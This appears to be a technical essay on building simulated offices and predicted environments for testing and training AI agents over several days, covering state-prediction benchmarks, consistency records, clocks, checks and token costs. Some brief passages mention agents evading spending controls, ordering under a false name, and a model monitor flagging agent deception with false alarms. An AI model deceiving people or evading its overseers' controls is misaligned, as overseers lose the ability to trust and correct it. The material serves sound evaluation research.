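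File access also helps only with facts that somebody has written down. If the simulator adds a reservation to the stock sheet, the promise to set aside 60 metres will survive. Otherwise, it will be lost unless the summary includes it. A separate file of each colleague's commitments would also cover promises, opinions and unfinished arguments, but something still has to identify the commitments in a chat, and a language model doing this can miss one.

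Designers can avoid the problem by generating the colleagues' messages in advance. In AutoBuddy, Chen and colleagues use a language model to help generate the organisation and its tasks. Before any agent runs, an automatic check confirms that every request includes the details the right answer depends on, such as the recipients or the document to update. Evaluators can inspect these messages as closely as they like, and the colleagues' personalities don't fade from one day to the next. But with only prewritten messages, the clerk can't respond if the purchasing assistant asks whether the reserved cable is still there.

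## Models that predict the environment's responses

Suppose an evaluator wants to see how the purchasing assistant handles the company's bank account. A working imitation of the bank needs accounts, payment rules, login pages, error messages and a believable transaction history. A language model trained on text about many banks can instead write a plausible payment confirmation within seconds, given a list of the bank's functions and a request to pay $3,200 to the cable supplier. The same model can also simulate a courier or a tax office.

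Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues at Apple built a whole training set this way (*Simulate to Generalize*, 2026). Given twelve subject areas, such as finance and travel, language models designed 65 apps with 1,062 functions, wrote tasks for an agent to do in them, and generated the apps' responses to the agent's calls. None of the apps existed as working software. This process produced 13,506 records of completed tasks for training other agents.

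In one of them, the user of a food delivery app wants every item over $20 removed from the cart. When the agent opens the cart, the simulator makes up five items, including a ribeye at $28.99 and a salmon at $24.50. The agent removes those two and opens the cart again. The three cheaper items are still there at the same prices, and the total has fallen from $126.00 to $67.96, which is correct to the cent with tax still at 8.5%.

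The simulator generated the cart's contents only when the agent viewed the cart. It receives the user's request and instructions to mix relevant and irrelevant items, so the contents suit the task. This is useful for producing varied training material, but in a test, a second agent might find different contents and face an easier or harder task.

### Inferring the state or receiving it

At the next call, the simulator has to know what is in the cart. A history-based simulator works this out from the earlier calls and replies. A record-based simulator receives the current state as a list of fields and values, and sometimes also the code of the function that the agent called. In symbols:

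history-based: reply = f(h, a)

record-based: (reply, changes) = f(s, a, c), and then new state = Apply(s, changes)

Here h is the history, a is the agent's action, s is the current state and c is the code. Apply is ordinary software that makes the listed changes.

A history-based simulator can lose track of earlier changes. Suppose the purchasing assistant changes its delivery address in the supplier's shop on Monday and opens an order on Thursday. The simulator has to find Monday's call among hundreds of others and check that no later call reversed it. If it misses Monday's call, the order shows the old address. Some changes never appear in the history. An order confirmation rarely includes how much cable the supplier has left, so the simulator would have to calculate the stock from the last figure it gave, if any, and every order since.

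Designers also shorten the history to save time. Lee and colleagues' simulator receives only earlier calls to the same app. If the agent pays an invoice through the bank, the simulator for the supplier's shop has no record of the payment and may still list the invoice as unpaid. According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier system called SynthAgent takes another shortcut, saving each reply and repeating it whenever the agent makes the same call. This keeps replies consistent, but an agent that checked its cart, removed an item and checked again would still see the item there.

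Lee and colleagues had a newer model judge 26,716 simulated replies to see how often such losses occur. The judge accepted 96.0% of them, but many of the replies needed no memory of earlier calls. It accepted 88.7% of the replies to 469 calls that read something an earlier call had changed. If the purchasing assistant made 20 such calls in a week and the errors were independent, it would have about a 9% chance of getting only correct replies. The real error rate may be higher, because the sample contained only episodes that had already passed an automatic quality check.

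*Gecko* (2026) describes a simulator in which a language model writes each reply from an estimate of the current state, which the system updates after every call. An agent can use it to test a plan before using the real tools. The simulator doesn't have to reread everything for each reply, but a mistake in the estimate carries over to later replies.

Record-based simulators share this weakness if a language model updates the record, and *EnvSimBench* measures how often such updates are right.

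### One call that changes four fields

An invented example shows what such a prediction involves. The purchasing assistant has saved a draft order, number 17, for 800 metres of cable at $4 a metre. It now calls the shop's function for confirming an order. The code for that function does the following:

1. If there is too little cable in stock, return an error and change nothing.
2. Set the order's status to "confirmed".
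3. Subtract the length of the order from the stock.
4. Add the price to the customer's unpaid balance.
5. If the stock is now below 1,500 metres, switch on a restocking flag, which makes the shop order more cable from the factory overnight.

The simulator receives this code, the call and the values in the "before" column. It has to write the reply, "Order 17 confirmed", and list every change.

| Field | Before | Correct value after | A plausible prediction |
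|---|---|---|---|
| Status of order 17 | draft | confirmed | confirmed |
| Cable in stock | 2,000 m | 1,200 m | 1,200 m |
| Customer's unpaid balance | $1,500 | $4,700 | $4,700 |
| Restocking flag | off | on | off |

*EnvSimBench* marks the reply and the state separately, and each has to match exactly. The prediction in the last column gets the mark for the reply but not for the state, because one of its four fields is wrong. This is strict, but the missing change matters because no cable arrives overnight, and on Thursday the shop refuses an order for 1,500 metres that it should have been able to fill. The agent sees no contradiction, because the refusal agrees with the stock figure.

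A similar call in the benchmark records the return of equipment. It should update four fields and add an entry to a log, but no model predicted all of these changes correctly. GPT-5.4 got all four fields right but gave the log entry the wrong identifier. Four other models gave the equipment a plausible status that didn't appear in the code.

### Results on 400 calls

To collect such calls, Liu and colleagues let an agent work in 191 small simulated environments whose functions were real code, and recorded the state before and after each call. They selected 400 calls from 167 of these environments. Of these calls, 100 should change nothing, because they either fail or only read information. The other 300 change between one and twelve fields. Running the code supplied the correct answers, so no language model had to judge the results.

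An evaluator who has the code would normally run it instead of asking a model to predict the outcome. The benchmark is useful because it isolates one skill under favourable conditions, where the simulator has the correct state and the exact rules. A simulator of a real bank would also have to guess the bank's rules.

Seven models took the test without step-by-step reasoning. They correctly predicted no change in 99% to 100% of the cases where the state should stay the same, but they predicted the new state correctly in only 10% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 23% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the cases where it should change. The next table shows the range across the seven models by number of changes. Its last column comes from a larger set that Liu and colleagues made later, with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12.

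| Fields changed | State correct, original 400 calls | State correct, larger set of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

Liu and colleagues call this drop the "state-change cliff". Accuracy falls faster than it would if errors on each field were independent. MiniMax-M2.7 was right on 72% of calls that changed one field. At the same accuracy per field, it would have been right on 52% of calls with two changes and 19% of those with five, but it was right on only 28% and 2%. One reason is that the additional changes tend to be side effects, such as log entries and flags, which are easier to overlook than the change the agent asked for.

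Accuracy recovers slightly when a call makes more than six changes, particularly in the original set, where one model reached 50% at seven changes. Most of the correct answers there involved repetitive updates. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar makes ten changes that follow the same pattern. A call that updates five unrelated fields is harder because the model has to work out each value separately.

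Code often writes the current time or a random identifier when it runs, and nobody could predict these values exactly. Such values appeared in 23% to 28% of failed predictions with three or more changes. Leaving out those calls would raise GPT-5.4's success rate on calls with three or more changes from about 19% to about 25%, so most of the failures are real prediction errors. A designer can remove this problem by having ordinary software supply the time and the identifiers.

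Training helps with the simpler calls. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples. It predicted the right state on 45.3% of the 400 calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models. It was right on 80% of calls that changed one field but only 2% of those that changed five.

### Correct replies that hide a wrong state

GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply to 82% of the calls that changed something, but predicted the right state for only 21% of them. When three or more fields should have changed and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) still gave the correct reply in 50% to 64% of cases.

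Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 gave far fewer correct replies, mainly because of formatting. They often wrote only the message, such as "Security not found", where the software would have returned it inside a structured error. Liu and colleagues note that this could make the models' mistakes easier to notice. But a monitor that flags every oddly formatted reply would also flag many calls where the state is right.

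Some models ignored the state they had received. In one case the record showed a task as "in progress", and the agent asked to mark it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, giving the invented reason that an earlier task was unfinished, and MiniMax-M2.7 falsely reported that the task didn't exist. In another case, four models rejected three valid wildlife observations. Three of the four objected to the latitudes, including 38.75, roughly the latitude of Lisbon. Real software often forbids completing a task twice or entering impossible coordinates, so the models were probably applying patterns learned from such software instead of following the code they had been given.

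In a multi-day test, a refusal invented by the model simulating the environment can do more harm than a missing log entry. The purchasing assistant might try all afternoon to get around a spending limit that doesn't exist, and an evaluator might then blame it for evading the company's controls.

Reasoning before answering did little to improve most models' predictions of the state. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning switched on, the seven models predicted the right state for 19.0% to 24.7% of the calls that changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, but the other six moved by less than three percentage points. Some models' replies improved much more. On the same calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12% correct replies to 61%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 73% to 86%. Better replies are useful to an evaluator, but they also make a wrong state harder to spot. All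 seven models are now several releases old, and current ones may well do better.

### Replaying simulated successes in the real environment

*EnvSimBench* checks one call at a time. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether whole episodes in a predicted world would also work in the real one. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tens of thousands of recorded episodes from four text environments. Three were closed worlds with fixed rules: household chores, simple science experiments and a text adventure. The fourth was WebShop, a simulated online shop with a wide range of products. Both models are history-based simulators that also predict whether the task has succeeded. In the household and science worlds, they start with a full description of the initial state.

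Training made single-step predictions much more accurate. In the science world, the trained Qwen model's predictions exactly matched the next text 98.6% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the best general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three examples in its prompt.

For whole episodes, Li, Wang and colleagues let an agent complete tasks inside the predicted world, then repeated the same actions in the real environment and counted how many tasks succeeded there. They divided this by the success rate of the same agent working directly in the real environment:

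consistency ratio = (success rate of replayed actions) / (success rate in the real environment)

GPT-4o, for example, completed 29.4% of WebShop tasks when working there directly. The actions it took in the predicted shop succeeded 16.5% of the time when replayed in the real one, so its ratio was 0.56. Across seven agents, the Qwen world model's ratio averaged 0.96 in the household world, 0.91 in the science world and 0.92 in the text adventure, but only 0.67 in WebShop. The Llama model did somewhat better in WebShop, at 0.76.

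The shop is harder to predict because its rules don't determine what a search returns. A model that has learned how shop pages work can't predict which kettles this shop sells. When the episodes began with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The purchasing assistant's designers could similarly take the supplier's product list from a file and have the model predict only how the shop responds to orders.

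Scores inside the predicted world can be inaccurate even when the consistency ratio is high. In the real science environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66% of its tasks and GPT-4-turbo 37%. In the Qwen model's version, Claude completed 46% and GPT-4-turbo 50%. Their consistency ratios were high, at 0.88 and 0.99, but an evaluator relying on the simulated scores would have ranked the two agents in the wrong order. When Li, Wang and colleagues replayed the actions in the real environment, Claude's success rate rose to 58% and GPT-4-turbo's fell to 37%. The world model had therefore misclassified some of Claude's successful runs as failures and some of GPT-4-turbo's failed runs as successes. Evaluators should compare the simulated and real scores directly, on at least a sample of tasks, as well as checking the ratio.

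The predicted worlds were also less reliable for weaker agents. GPT-4o mini had a ratio of 0.70 in the science world and 0.16 in WebShop. The training episodes all came from GPT-4o, and a weaker agent takes more actions that GPT-4o would never try. In a separate experiment in the science world, adding episodes from several other agents to the training data raised GPT-4o mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. This weakness is a problem for evaluators because they are often looking for unusual behaviour. A simulator trained only on sensible purchasing may respond badly when an agent tries to order from its own supplier under a false name.

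### Why training tolerates a worse simulator

Developers have had more success using predicted worlds to train agents. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Simia. Its simulator receives the list of tools, the expected reply formats, one example episode and the history so far, and makes up any other details it needs. When an agent looks up a customer whose profile is not in the history, the simulator invents an email address, a home address and a date of birth.

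One study trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on office tasks, using o4-mini to simulate the office software and determine whether each task had succeeded. It then tested the trained agents in the real OfficeBench software on tasks that needed two or three apps.

| Training of the agent | Two-app tasks completed | Three-app tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
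| Reinforcement learning in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Reinforcement learning in the simulated software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Agents may have learned more from the simulated software because it was less faithful. The real software returned the same short error message every time, while the messages generated by o4-mini identified the specific problem, such as a meeting that overlapped with a lunch break. This detail can help an agent learn, but in a test it would make the agent's score too high, because the real software doesn't provide it.

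A simulator with no memory can still produce useful training data. Lee and colleagues made a second version of their training set with a simulator that saw only the current call, so it couldn't keep a shopping cart consistent from one call to the next. Before training, the model Qwen3.5-9B completed 25.2% of tasks in the standard test of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps that run as real code. Training on the version without memory raised this to 58.7%, and training on the version with memory raised it to 74.5%. The simulator with memory gave better results for all seven models they trained, but for Qwen3.5-9B, the one without memory was enough to achieve more than half of the improvement.

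Training can tolerate flawed simulated episodes because no single episode matters much. Developers can generate thousands of short ones and discard the bad ones. In one part of their data, Lee and colleagues kept only about 60% of the tasks they started with. Developers also test the agent in real software to see whether the training worked. In an evaluation, the simulated episode is itself the test, and there may be only a few episodes if each lasts five days.

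Most of the evidence on predicted worlds concerns training. Simia and the system by Lee and colleagues were built to train agents, and *EnvSimBench* evaluates simulators that developers would use for the same purpose. *From Word to World* comes closest to evaluation because it compares agents' scores in the predicted world and the actual environment, but it applies predicted worlds to training and to letting an agent check a purchase before paying. Evaluators also use predicted tool results, for example in safety audits and replays of recorded deployments, but these studies don't show that a predicted world can support a fair test over several days.

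### Predicting web pages, screens and video

A model can predict the pages that a browser or desktop agent sees, either as text or as images. Li, Wang and colleagues mention two systems for web navigation, WMA and RLVR-World, that predict changes to the accessibility tree, a text outline of a page's headings, buttons and fields that screen readers use. Desktop programs have similar outlines. These outlines suit an office test fairly well because prices and order numbers remain ordinary text that software can compare with a record. Researchers have mostly tested such models one step at a time, so WebShop's ratio of 0.67 is a better guide to how they might perform over a whole episode. Their memory is usually the text of earlier pages, and they can lose changes in the same ways as other history-based simulators.

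Video world models generate the images that a user or an agent sees while moving through a scene. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates the scene from a written description. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, August 2025) reported that the model ran at 24 frames a second and stayed consistent for a few minutes. It generates each frame from earlier ones, using up to a minute of past detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. It has no stored 3D model of the scene, so a box on a shelf that has been out of view for more than a minute may reappear in a different place.

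Its successor, Genie 4, appeared on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. That implies a one-minute limit for Genie 3, which matches the length of its memory but is shorter than the "few minutes" in its original announcement. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives "a few minutes" as the new model's limit on continuous interaction, and warns that objects and visual details drift more as a simulation runs longer or after several complicated edits.

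Genie 4 also uses a language model, Gemini, to monitor and steer the scene between the user's inputs, according to a company explanation quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026). Gemini can plan a sequence of events and check the frames against it, so the system stores what should happen as well as what the scene looked like. This has not extended consistency beyond a few minutes, and the purchasing assistant's week of five eight-hour days lasts 1,200 times as long as a two-minute scene.

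Google DeepMind suggests using these worlds to train and test agents, and gives the example of a robot arm in a laboratory. Short physical tasks like this work well, since picking up a pipette takes seconds. Office work is a poor fit even for a short test, because Genie 4 often produces legible text only if the words were in the original description. An agent could walk through its simulated warehouse and see shelves of cable, but might not be able to read the labels.

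## Keeping files, people, websites and prices in agreement

In a simulated office, a mail server written as code, a colleague played by a language model and a predicted supplier page can each stay consistent all week and still contradict one another. For example, the mail server might hold an order for 800 metres of cable while the colleague remembers approving 600 and the supplier's page lists no order.

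Meta's researchers ran into this problem when they filled the phone apps of Gaia2, a benchmark that runs on the platform described in *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025). They had a language model write the apps' contents in a fixed order, starting with the contacts, so that later emails and messages involved people from the contact list. But a message can still give a time that clashes with the calendar, two people can be close friends in one app and strangers in another, and a message can mention a photo that isn't in the file system.

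### One purchase order, six conditions

Purchase order 17 shows how many links a single transaction needs. For each metre of cable, the supplier charges $1 for manufacturing plus the cost of 0.3 kilograms of copper. On Tuesday copper costs $10 a kilogram, so the cable costs $4 a metre. At 10:40 the purchasing assistant saves a $3,200 order for 800 metres as a file. At 10:52 it emails the file to the head of purchasing, who approves it by chat at 11:30. At 11:45 the assistant places the order on the supplier's website, which promises delivery on Thursday. The company's bank pays when the cable arrives.

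| Condition | What has to hold for order 17 |
|---|---|
| Sequence | The assistant saves the file before emailing it, and the approval comes after the email and before the order |
| Document | The attachment matches the file as it stood at 10:52, even if the assistant edits the file later |
| Knowledge | The head of purchasing can approve only what the email contained |
| Price | The order, the confirmation and the invoice all use $4, which follows from Tuesday's copper price |
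| Goods | The supplier's stock falls from 2,000 to 1,200 metres, and on delivery the warehouse's rises from 200 to 1,000 |
| Money | The bank balance falls by $3,200 on delivery, and the accountant's sheet shows the same payment |

Now suppose the lorry breaks down and the cable arrives on Friday at 15:00. The supplier's order page has to show the new date, and the delivery slot in the calendar has to move. The warehouse still has only 200 metres on Friday morning, when the production manager wants to start a job that needs 900. The bank can't pay on Thursday, the accountant can't book the payment, and the warehouse clerk can't mention unloading the cable. If the assistant buys the missing 700 metres elsewhere, it pays that day's copper price. Only the file, the attachment and the original price stay the same.

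A simulator that changes only the supplier's page would break several of these conditions. The designs described so far leave much of the work of keeping things consistent to the author. In *VibeLifeBench*, for example, each service has its own data and starting records. An overnight change can mark a flight as delayed, but if the airline should also send an email, the author presumably has to write that too.

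### One record, many views

The most reliable remedy is to store each fact once. The simulator keeps a single list of dated events, and every part of the office works out what to show from that list:

view of part i at time t = Vᵢ(E(t))

E(t) is the list of all events up to simulated time t, including the starting records. Vᵢ is the code that turns this list into one view, such as an inbox, a stock page or a bank balance. A late delivery is added to the list as one new entry, and every view that depends on it changes together. Two views can then disagree only if the code for one of them is wrong.

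Simulated people also need limited views of the record, because a colleague shouldn't know everything in it. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) applies the same idea to the working agent, which sees simulated collaborators' private reference files only after they share them.

A shared record also makes checking manageable. *BARC-Bench* (2026) describes simulated organisations in which a customer's email may refer to a stored contract and a chat about prices, and the designers took care to make the three agree. An agent can open about 817 items on average. Checking every pair of items would take about 333,000 comparisons, while checking each item against a shared record would take 817.

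*OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company on this principle. Ordinary code holds the facts, while language models propose each day's events and write the emails, tickets and chat messages. A proposed event takes effect only if a piece of code called the validator accepts it. The validator checks, for instance, that everyone involved exists and that nobody holds a celebration while the company's systems are failing. Once an event is accepted, the code records it and puts the relevant facts into the prompt for each document about it.

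In Flynt's worked example, a database fault lasts 62.3 hours. The code looks up which customers depend on that database, marks one customer's support ticket as urgent and its contract renewal as at risk, and triggers a complaint by email. The customer's next invoice includes a $200 credit, because the fault touched three calendar days, the contract tolerates one, and each further day adds a credit of 2% of the $5,000 monthly fee. Customers who don't use the database have no reason to complain, and an evaluator can rely on their silence.

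Flynt also compared OrgForge's documents about ten such incidents with documents that a language model wrote from a short brief. The names and ticket numbers in the model's documents agreed better when it could see its earlier ones (0.85 out of 1) than when it wrote each one separately (0.65). Agreement with the brief hardly changed, at 0.54 and 0.53. If an early document invented a cause for the fault, the later ones repeated it. OrgForge's documents scored 0.996 for agreement with the recorded facts. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test was small and OrgForge produced about 20 documents per incident, against five for the other methods. The repeated inventions matter more than the exact gap, because a checker that only compares documents with one another would miss them. In the purchasing office, for example, five messages could agree on a discount that the bank balance doesn't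 reflect.

When a model in OrgForge decides something, such as whether a colleague's code passes review, the system takes the decision from a separate field and ignores the wording. This protects the record but would cause trouble in a live test, where the agent reads the wording. If the head of purchasing writes "Looks good to me" while the field contains a refusal, the agent sees an approval that doesn't exist. It is safer to settle the decision first and then have the model phrase it.

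In *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) describe their company's generator, in which 66 imitation business programs agree without exchanging data. Each program builds the same fictional company from the same random seed and shows only its own part. A sales call, for example, appears with its transcript in the call-recording program and as an entry under the customer in the sales program. This works because the agent can't change anything, since the benchmark that runs on this data rejects every attempt to write (*The Era by Eon Benchmark*, 2026). Once the purchasing assistant can place an order, each program needs the list of the assistant's actions as well as the seed.

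The generator also draws some values from their own small random generators, each with a seed that combines the company's seed, the record and the purpose of the value. This method suits live tests because a simulator that chose the lorry driver's name this way would give the same name to every agent that asked, regardless of when it asked or what it had done before.

The record should also contain the office's mistakes. *SynthCorp* (2026) describes a simulated coffee shop whose sales table has gaps in one column and some drinks priced at $0. The gaps come from a menu change on the third day and the $0 prices from a staff-drinks policy on the tenth, although both look like faults in the simulator. The simulation log contains the menu change and the policy.

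### A resident who never arrived

A shared database can still contradict itself if two of its entries hold the same fact. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of a self-governing town for 15 days each, with ten agents per town. At the start of every turn, code rebuilds the agent's prompt from a database, including the time, the weather, the agent's location and money, and the other residents. Code also blocks any action whose conditions aren't met, such as voting away from the town hall, even if the agent believes they are. According to a summary on Emergence AI's website, also titled *Emergence World*, the same database holds the agents' memories, conversations and relationships.

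In the town that mixed four language models, agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared in the list of residents. The three surviving agents spent several days preparing a welcome, which included a protocol and a published letter. An audit later classed a claim about Lux as misinformation because Lux was not in the database, even though the proposal's status gave agents some reason to believe Lux existed. Using code to derive the status from the list of residents would have prevented this mismatch.

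### When a colleague improvises

Simulated colleagues will still invent things, because a natural reply often includes a detail that nobody planned. On Wednesday the assistant asks whether the delivery is on track, and the model that plays the head of purchasing drafts: "I spoke to the supplier yesterday. Thursday is fine." The record contains the Thursday delivery but no conversation with the supplier. The simulator can reject the draft, or it can make the call part of the world's history. One procedure for deciding is:

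1. Hold the draft back. Have a language model list its factual claims as fields: who did what, and when.
2. Look up each claim in the record. If it is there and the speaker could know it, accept it.
3. If a claim conflicts with the record, reject the draft, unless the record already gives this person that mistake or that lie.
4. If a claim is new and affects a price, a stock level, a deadline, a permission or anything else that the test grades, reject the draft.
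5. Compare any other new claim with everything the agent has already seen. If the two can't both be true, reject the draft.
6. Write the remaining new claims into the record, with the time each event happened and the time the simulator added it. Update every view, including what the other people involved know.
7. Send the message. After a rejection, give the model the relevant facts and ask for another draft. After three rejections, send "I'll check and get back to you", and record that promise too.

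The Thursday delivery passes at step 2. The call passes if the head of purchasing was free on Tuesday afternoon and the agent has seen nothing that rules it out. The simulation then adds the call to Tuesday's phone log and the conversation to the simulated supplier's prompt, so the supplier will remember the call if the agent mentions it. But if the agent opened the complete phone log on Wednesday morning and found no call, the simulation can no longer add one, because an absence the agent has observed is as fixed as any other fact.

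How many details to accept depends on the purpose of the test. Accepting more makes conversations livelier, but two agents that ask different questions end up with different histories. An evaluator who wants to compare agents should probably accept only harmless details.

Step 1 is the weak point because a model can overlook a claim. For example, the phrase "as agreed on the phone" implies that a phone call took place. Supplying the facts in advance, as OrgForge does, gives the model less reason to invent. Flynt's scores measure whether the recorded facts appear in the text and whether its names and ticket numbers are real. An invented call between two real people would lower neither score, so the scores don't show how often the model still invents details.

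### Clocks

The sequence condition requires a clock, but a simulated office can easily have several: one in the record, one on the computer that stores the files, and one for each colleague's working day.

The simplest clock moves forward by a set amount per tool call, as in Vending-Bench. This makes runs easy to repeat, but an agent can think for an hour without any simulated time passing. In ARE, the clock runs while the agent works. ARE logs everything that happens as an event. Designers schedule an event for a fixed time or a set delay after another event, and it occurs only after all the events it depends on. For example, a dispatch notice could follow an hour after the order, and the delivery could require both the dispatch and an open warehouse. When the agent calls a tool to wait, the simulator jumps from one scheduled event to the next instead of keeping pace with real time.

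If the clock runs while the model generates an answer, delays from slow or broken servers also count against the agent. By default, Gaia2 therefore pauses the world during generation, then moves the clock forward by the time the answer took, leaving out time lost to server errors. In an alternative mode, every action takes one second. The choice of clock can change which model ranks higher. On tasks with deadlines, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 8% of the time with the default clock, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort never succeeded. With one second per action, GPT-5 succeeded 34% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 27%. These tasks lasted at most five minutes, so they don't show how either clock would work over a week.

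A clock that follows real time runs too slowly for a simulated office day. If the purchasing assistant takes 400 turns of ten seconds each, a day's work that begins at 9:00 ends at 10:07. Running the clock 7.2 times as fast stretches the work over eight hours, but then five minutes of hard thinking take up 36 minutes of the office day. Designers can also set a time for each kind of action, such as one minute to read an email and twenty to write a report.

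Skipping nights and weekends saves the most time, but when the clock jumps from Friday 18:00 to Monday 09:00, the simulator must still process every event in between, in order. Otherwise, Sunday's reply to Saturday's copper news could reach the inbox before the news itself. The simulator also needs a calendar of working days, so that a bank transfer that starts on Friday and takes two working days arrives on Tuesday.

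Colleagues who answer instantly cause a different problem. OrgForge gives every employee a separate clock. When people interact, code sets all their clocks to the latest one and then adds the time the exchange takes, so no reply can carry an earlier time than the message it answers. The same rule works for the purchasing office:

time of reply = the later of (time of message, time the colleague is free) + time to answer

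If the assistant writes at 10:10 and the production manager is in a meeting until 11:00, a reply that takes five minutes to write should arrive at 11:05. The simulator should compose it from the record as it stands at 11:05, so that the manager knows about a stock change made at 10:30. Reply times should also vary, because an agent may notice if they are too regular. Gruenbaum and colleagues found 33 cases of evenly spaced timestamps and 21 of identical ones in 23 companies made with their generator's older settings.

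Slow jobs have to finish at the right simulated time, which rarely matches when the computer actually finishes them. Suppose the assistant starts a cost analysis at 14:00 that should take three office hours. If the computer finishes it in 20 seconds, the simulator has to hold the result back until 17:00. If the simulated clock reaches 17:00 while the computer is still working, the simulator has to stop the clock until the analysis is done.

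Files that the job writes take their dates from the computer's clock, which may be set to December while the simulated office is in March. Andrews and colleagues point out that if agents write and run their own code, Python's time library has to follow the simulated clock. The file system has to follow it too, or order 17 will have a modification time nine months after the email it is attached to.

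### Live websites and archived copies

Designers can give agents access to the live web instead of building an imitation. Live pages describe the real world and offer far more detail. But they change between runs, which makes results hard to reproduce, as Andrews and colleagues note, particularly when agents write as well as read. Live pages also reveal the real date. If the simulated office is in March and a news site leads with a story from December, the agent sees conflicting evidence about today's date. The copper price on a live exchange page won't match the price in the office's record either.

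Emergence World avoids the mismatch by running on New York time and taking its weather and news from live sources. As a result, 15 simulated days take 15 real days, and the simulator can't skip the nights. The five towns had the same weather and news schedules, and the designers can switch off the live sources to repeat a run under identical conditions.

An archived copy of a website is the same for every agent, and designers can choose one from the right week. But it contains only what somebody saved, so links may lead nowhere and the search box usually doesn't work. Pages saved at different times may also contradict each other, even if each was once correct. For example, an archive might have saved a supplier's product page in January and its price list in March. The agent also can't order anything from an archived site.

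Designers need a working copy of any site the agent has to act on. *OSWorld 2.0* hosts its own versions of mailboxes, banking portals and team chat, with starting contents that the designers control. In the purchasing office, the supplier's shop could be a working copy that takes its stock and prices from the event record, while pages archived before the simulated Monday could serve as background reading. Live pages are safe mainly for facts that don't change, such as the weight of copper in a standard cable.

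### Checks by code and by language model

Most of the six conditions compare numbers, times or files, so code can test them after every turn. It can confirm that the bank paid exactly $3,200, that the approval came after the email, and that the attachment matches the saved version. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* uses code to check that a named customer is the same one in every system. In AutoBuddy, Chen and colleagues link each document a task mentions to an exact revision, and the generator rejects the whole build if a link is missing. But code can't detect a conflict that nobody wrote a rule for, or one that exists only in prose.

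A language model can read the prose and may notice that "as agreed on the phone" implies a call, but it also raises many false alarms. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash search 70,489 actions in the five towns for deception and other violations, then checked its 81 deception flags against the credit ledger and the logs. Of these, 39 were confirmed, 11 were part of experiments the agents had announced, 14 were wrong, and 17 could not be settled from the records. In one false alarm, the model flagged an agent's truthful report of a theft and arson as a fabrication.

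Combining code with a language model works much better than using a model alone, at least for judging agents' work. Andrews and colleagues tested both approaches on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. A language model that received all the agent's actions and all the criteria agreed with the labels 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it accepted had been labelled as successes. The combined method agreed with the labels 98% of the time, using code to compare exact values, order and timing, and the same model to judge only flexible text such as the wording of an email.

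The same division of labour suits checking the simulated world for contradictions. If the accountant writes that the cable "came in at just over four dollars", a model can turn the phrase into a price and an order number, and code can compare them with the record, which lists $4. Each check needs another model call, so evaluators may prefer to check only messages that mention money, stock, dates or promises.

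## How cost grows with episode length

Checking a message against the record takes another language model call. Providers charge for each call by the token, at separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. A second simulated week may double or quadruple the bill, depending mostly on how much old text the models reread on each turn.

### Rereading the history

The harness has to send the purchasing assistant its whole history again on every turn. If each turn adds g tokens, the assistant reads g tokens on the first turn, 2g on the second and Tg on the last. The total is

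g · T(T + 1)/2 ≈ gT²/2

If g = 1,000 and the episode has 2,000 turns, the total is 2.0 billion tokens, of which only 2 million are new. An episode of ten working days would take 8.0 billion.

The harness can limit this by sending at most C tokens per turn. Once the history reaches the cap, every further turn costs the same, and the total is

CT − C²/(2g)

If the history is capped at 100,000 tokens, it reaches the cap after 100 turns. Token use grows linearly from then on, so the week takes about 195 million tokens and the fortnight about 395 million.

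Every model also has a limit on how many tokens it can read at once. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, that limit is 1 million for most of the company's recent models. The assistant's history reaches that length at turn 1,000, in the middle of Wednesday.

### Prompt caching

When a model reads a text, it computes intermediate results for each token. With prompt caching, the provider stores these results and reuses them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2 per million tokens were $8 for reading text without caching, $10 for reading new text and storing it for five minutes, $0.20 for reading text already in the cache, and $40 for output.

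Caching cuts the price of rereading to a fortieth but doesn't reduce the number of tokens reread, so doubling the number of turns still quadruples the rereading. If the assistant writes 500 of the 1,000 tokens that each turn adds, the new text costs 3 cents per turn throughout the week. Rereading adds 0.02 cents for every earlier turn, or 3 cents at turn 150 and 40 cents at turn 2,000.

| How the agent keeps its history | Tokens read, 5 days | Cost, 5 days | Tokens read, 10 days | Cost, 10 days |
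|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at full price | 2.0 billion | $16,000 | 8.0 billion | $64,100 |
| Everything, cached | 2.0 billion | $460 | 8.0 billion | $1,720 |
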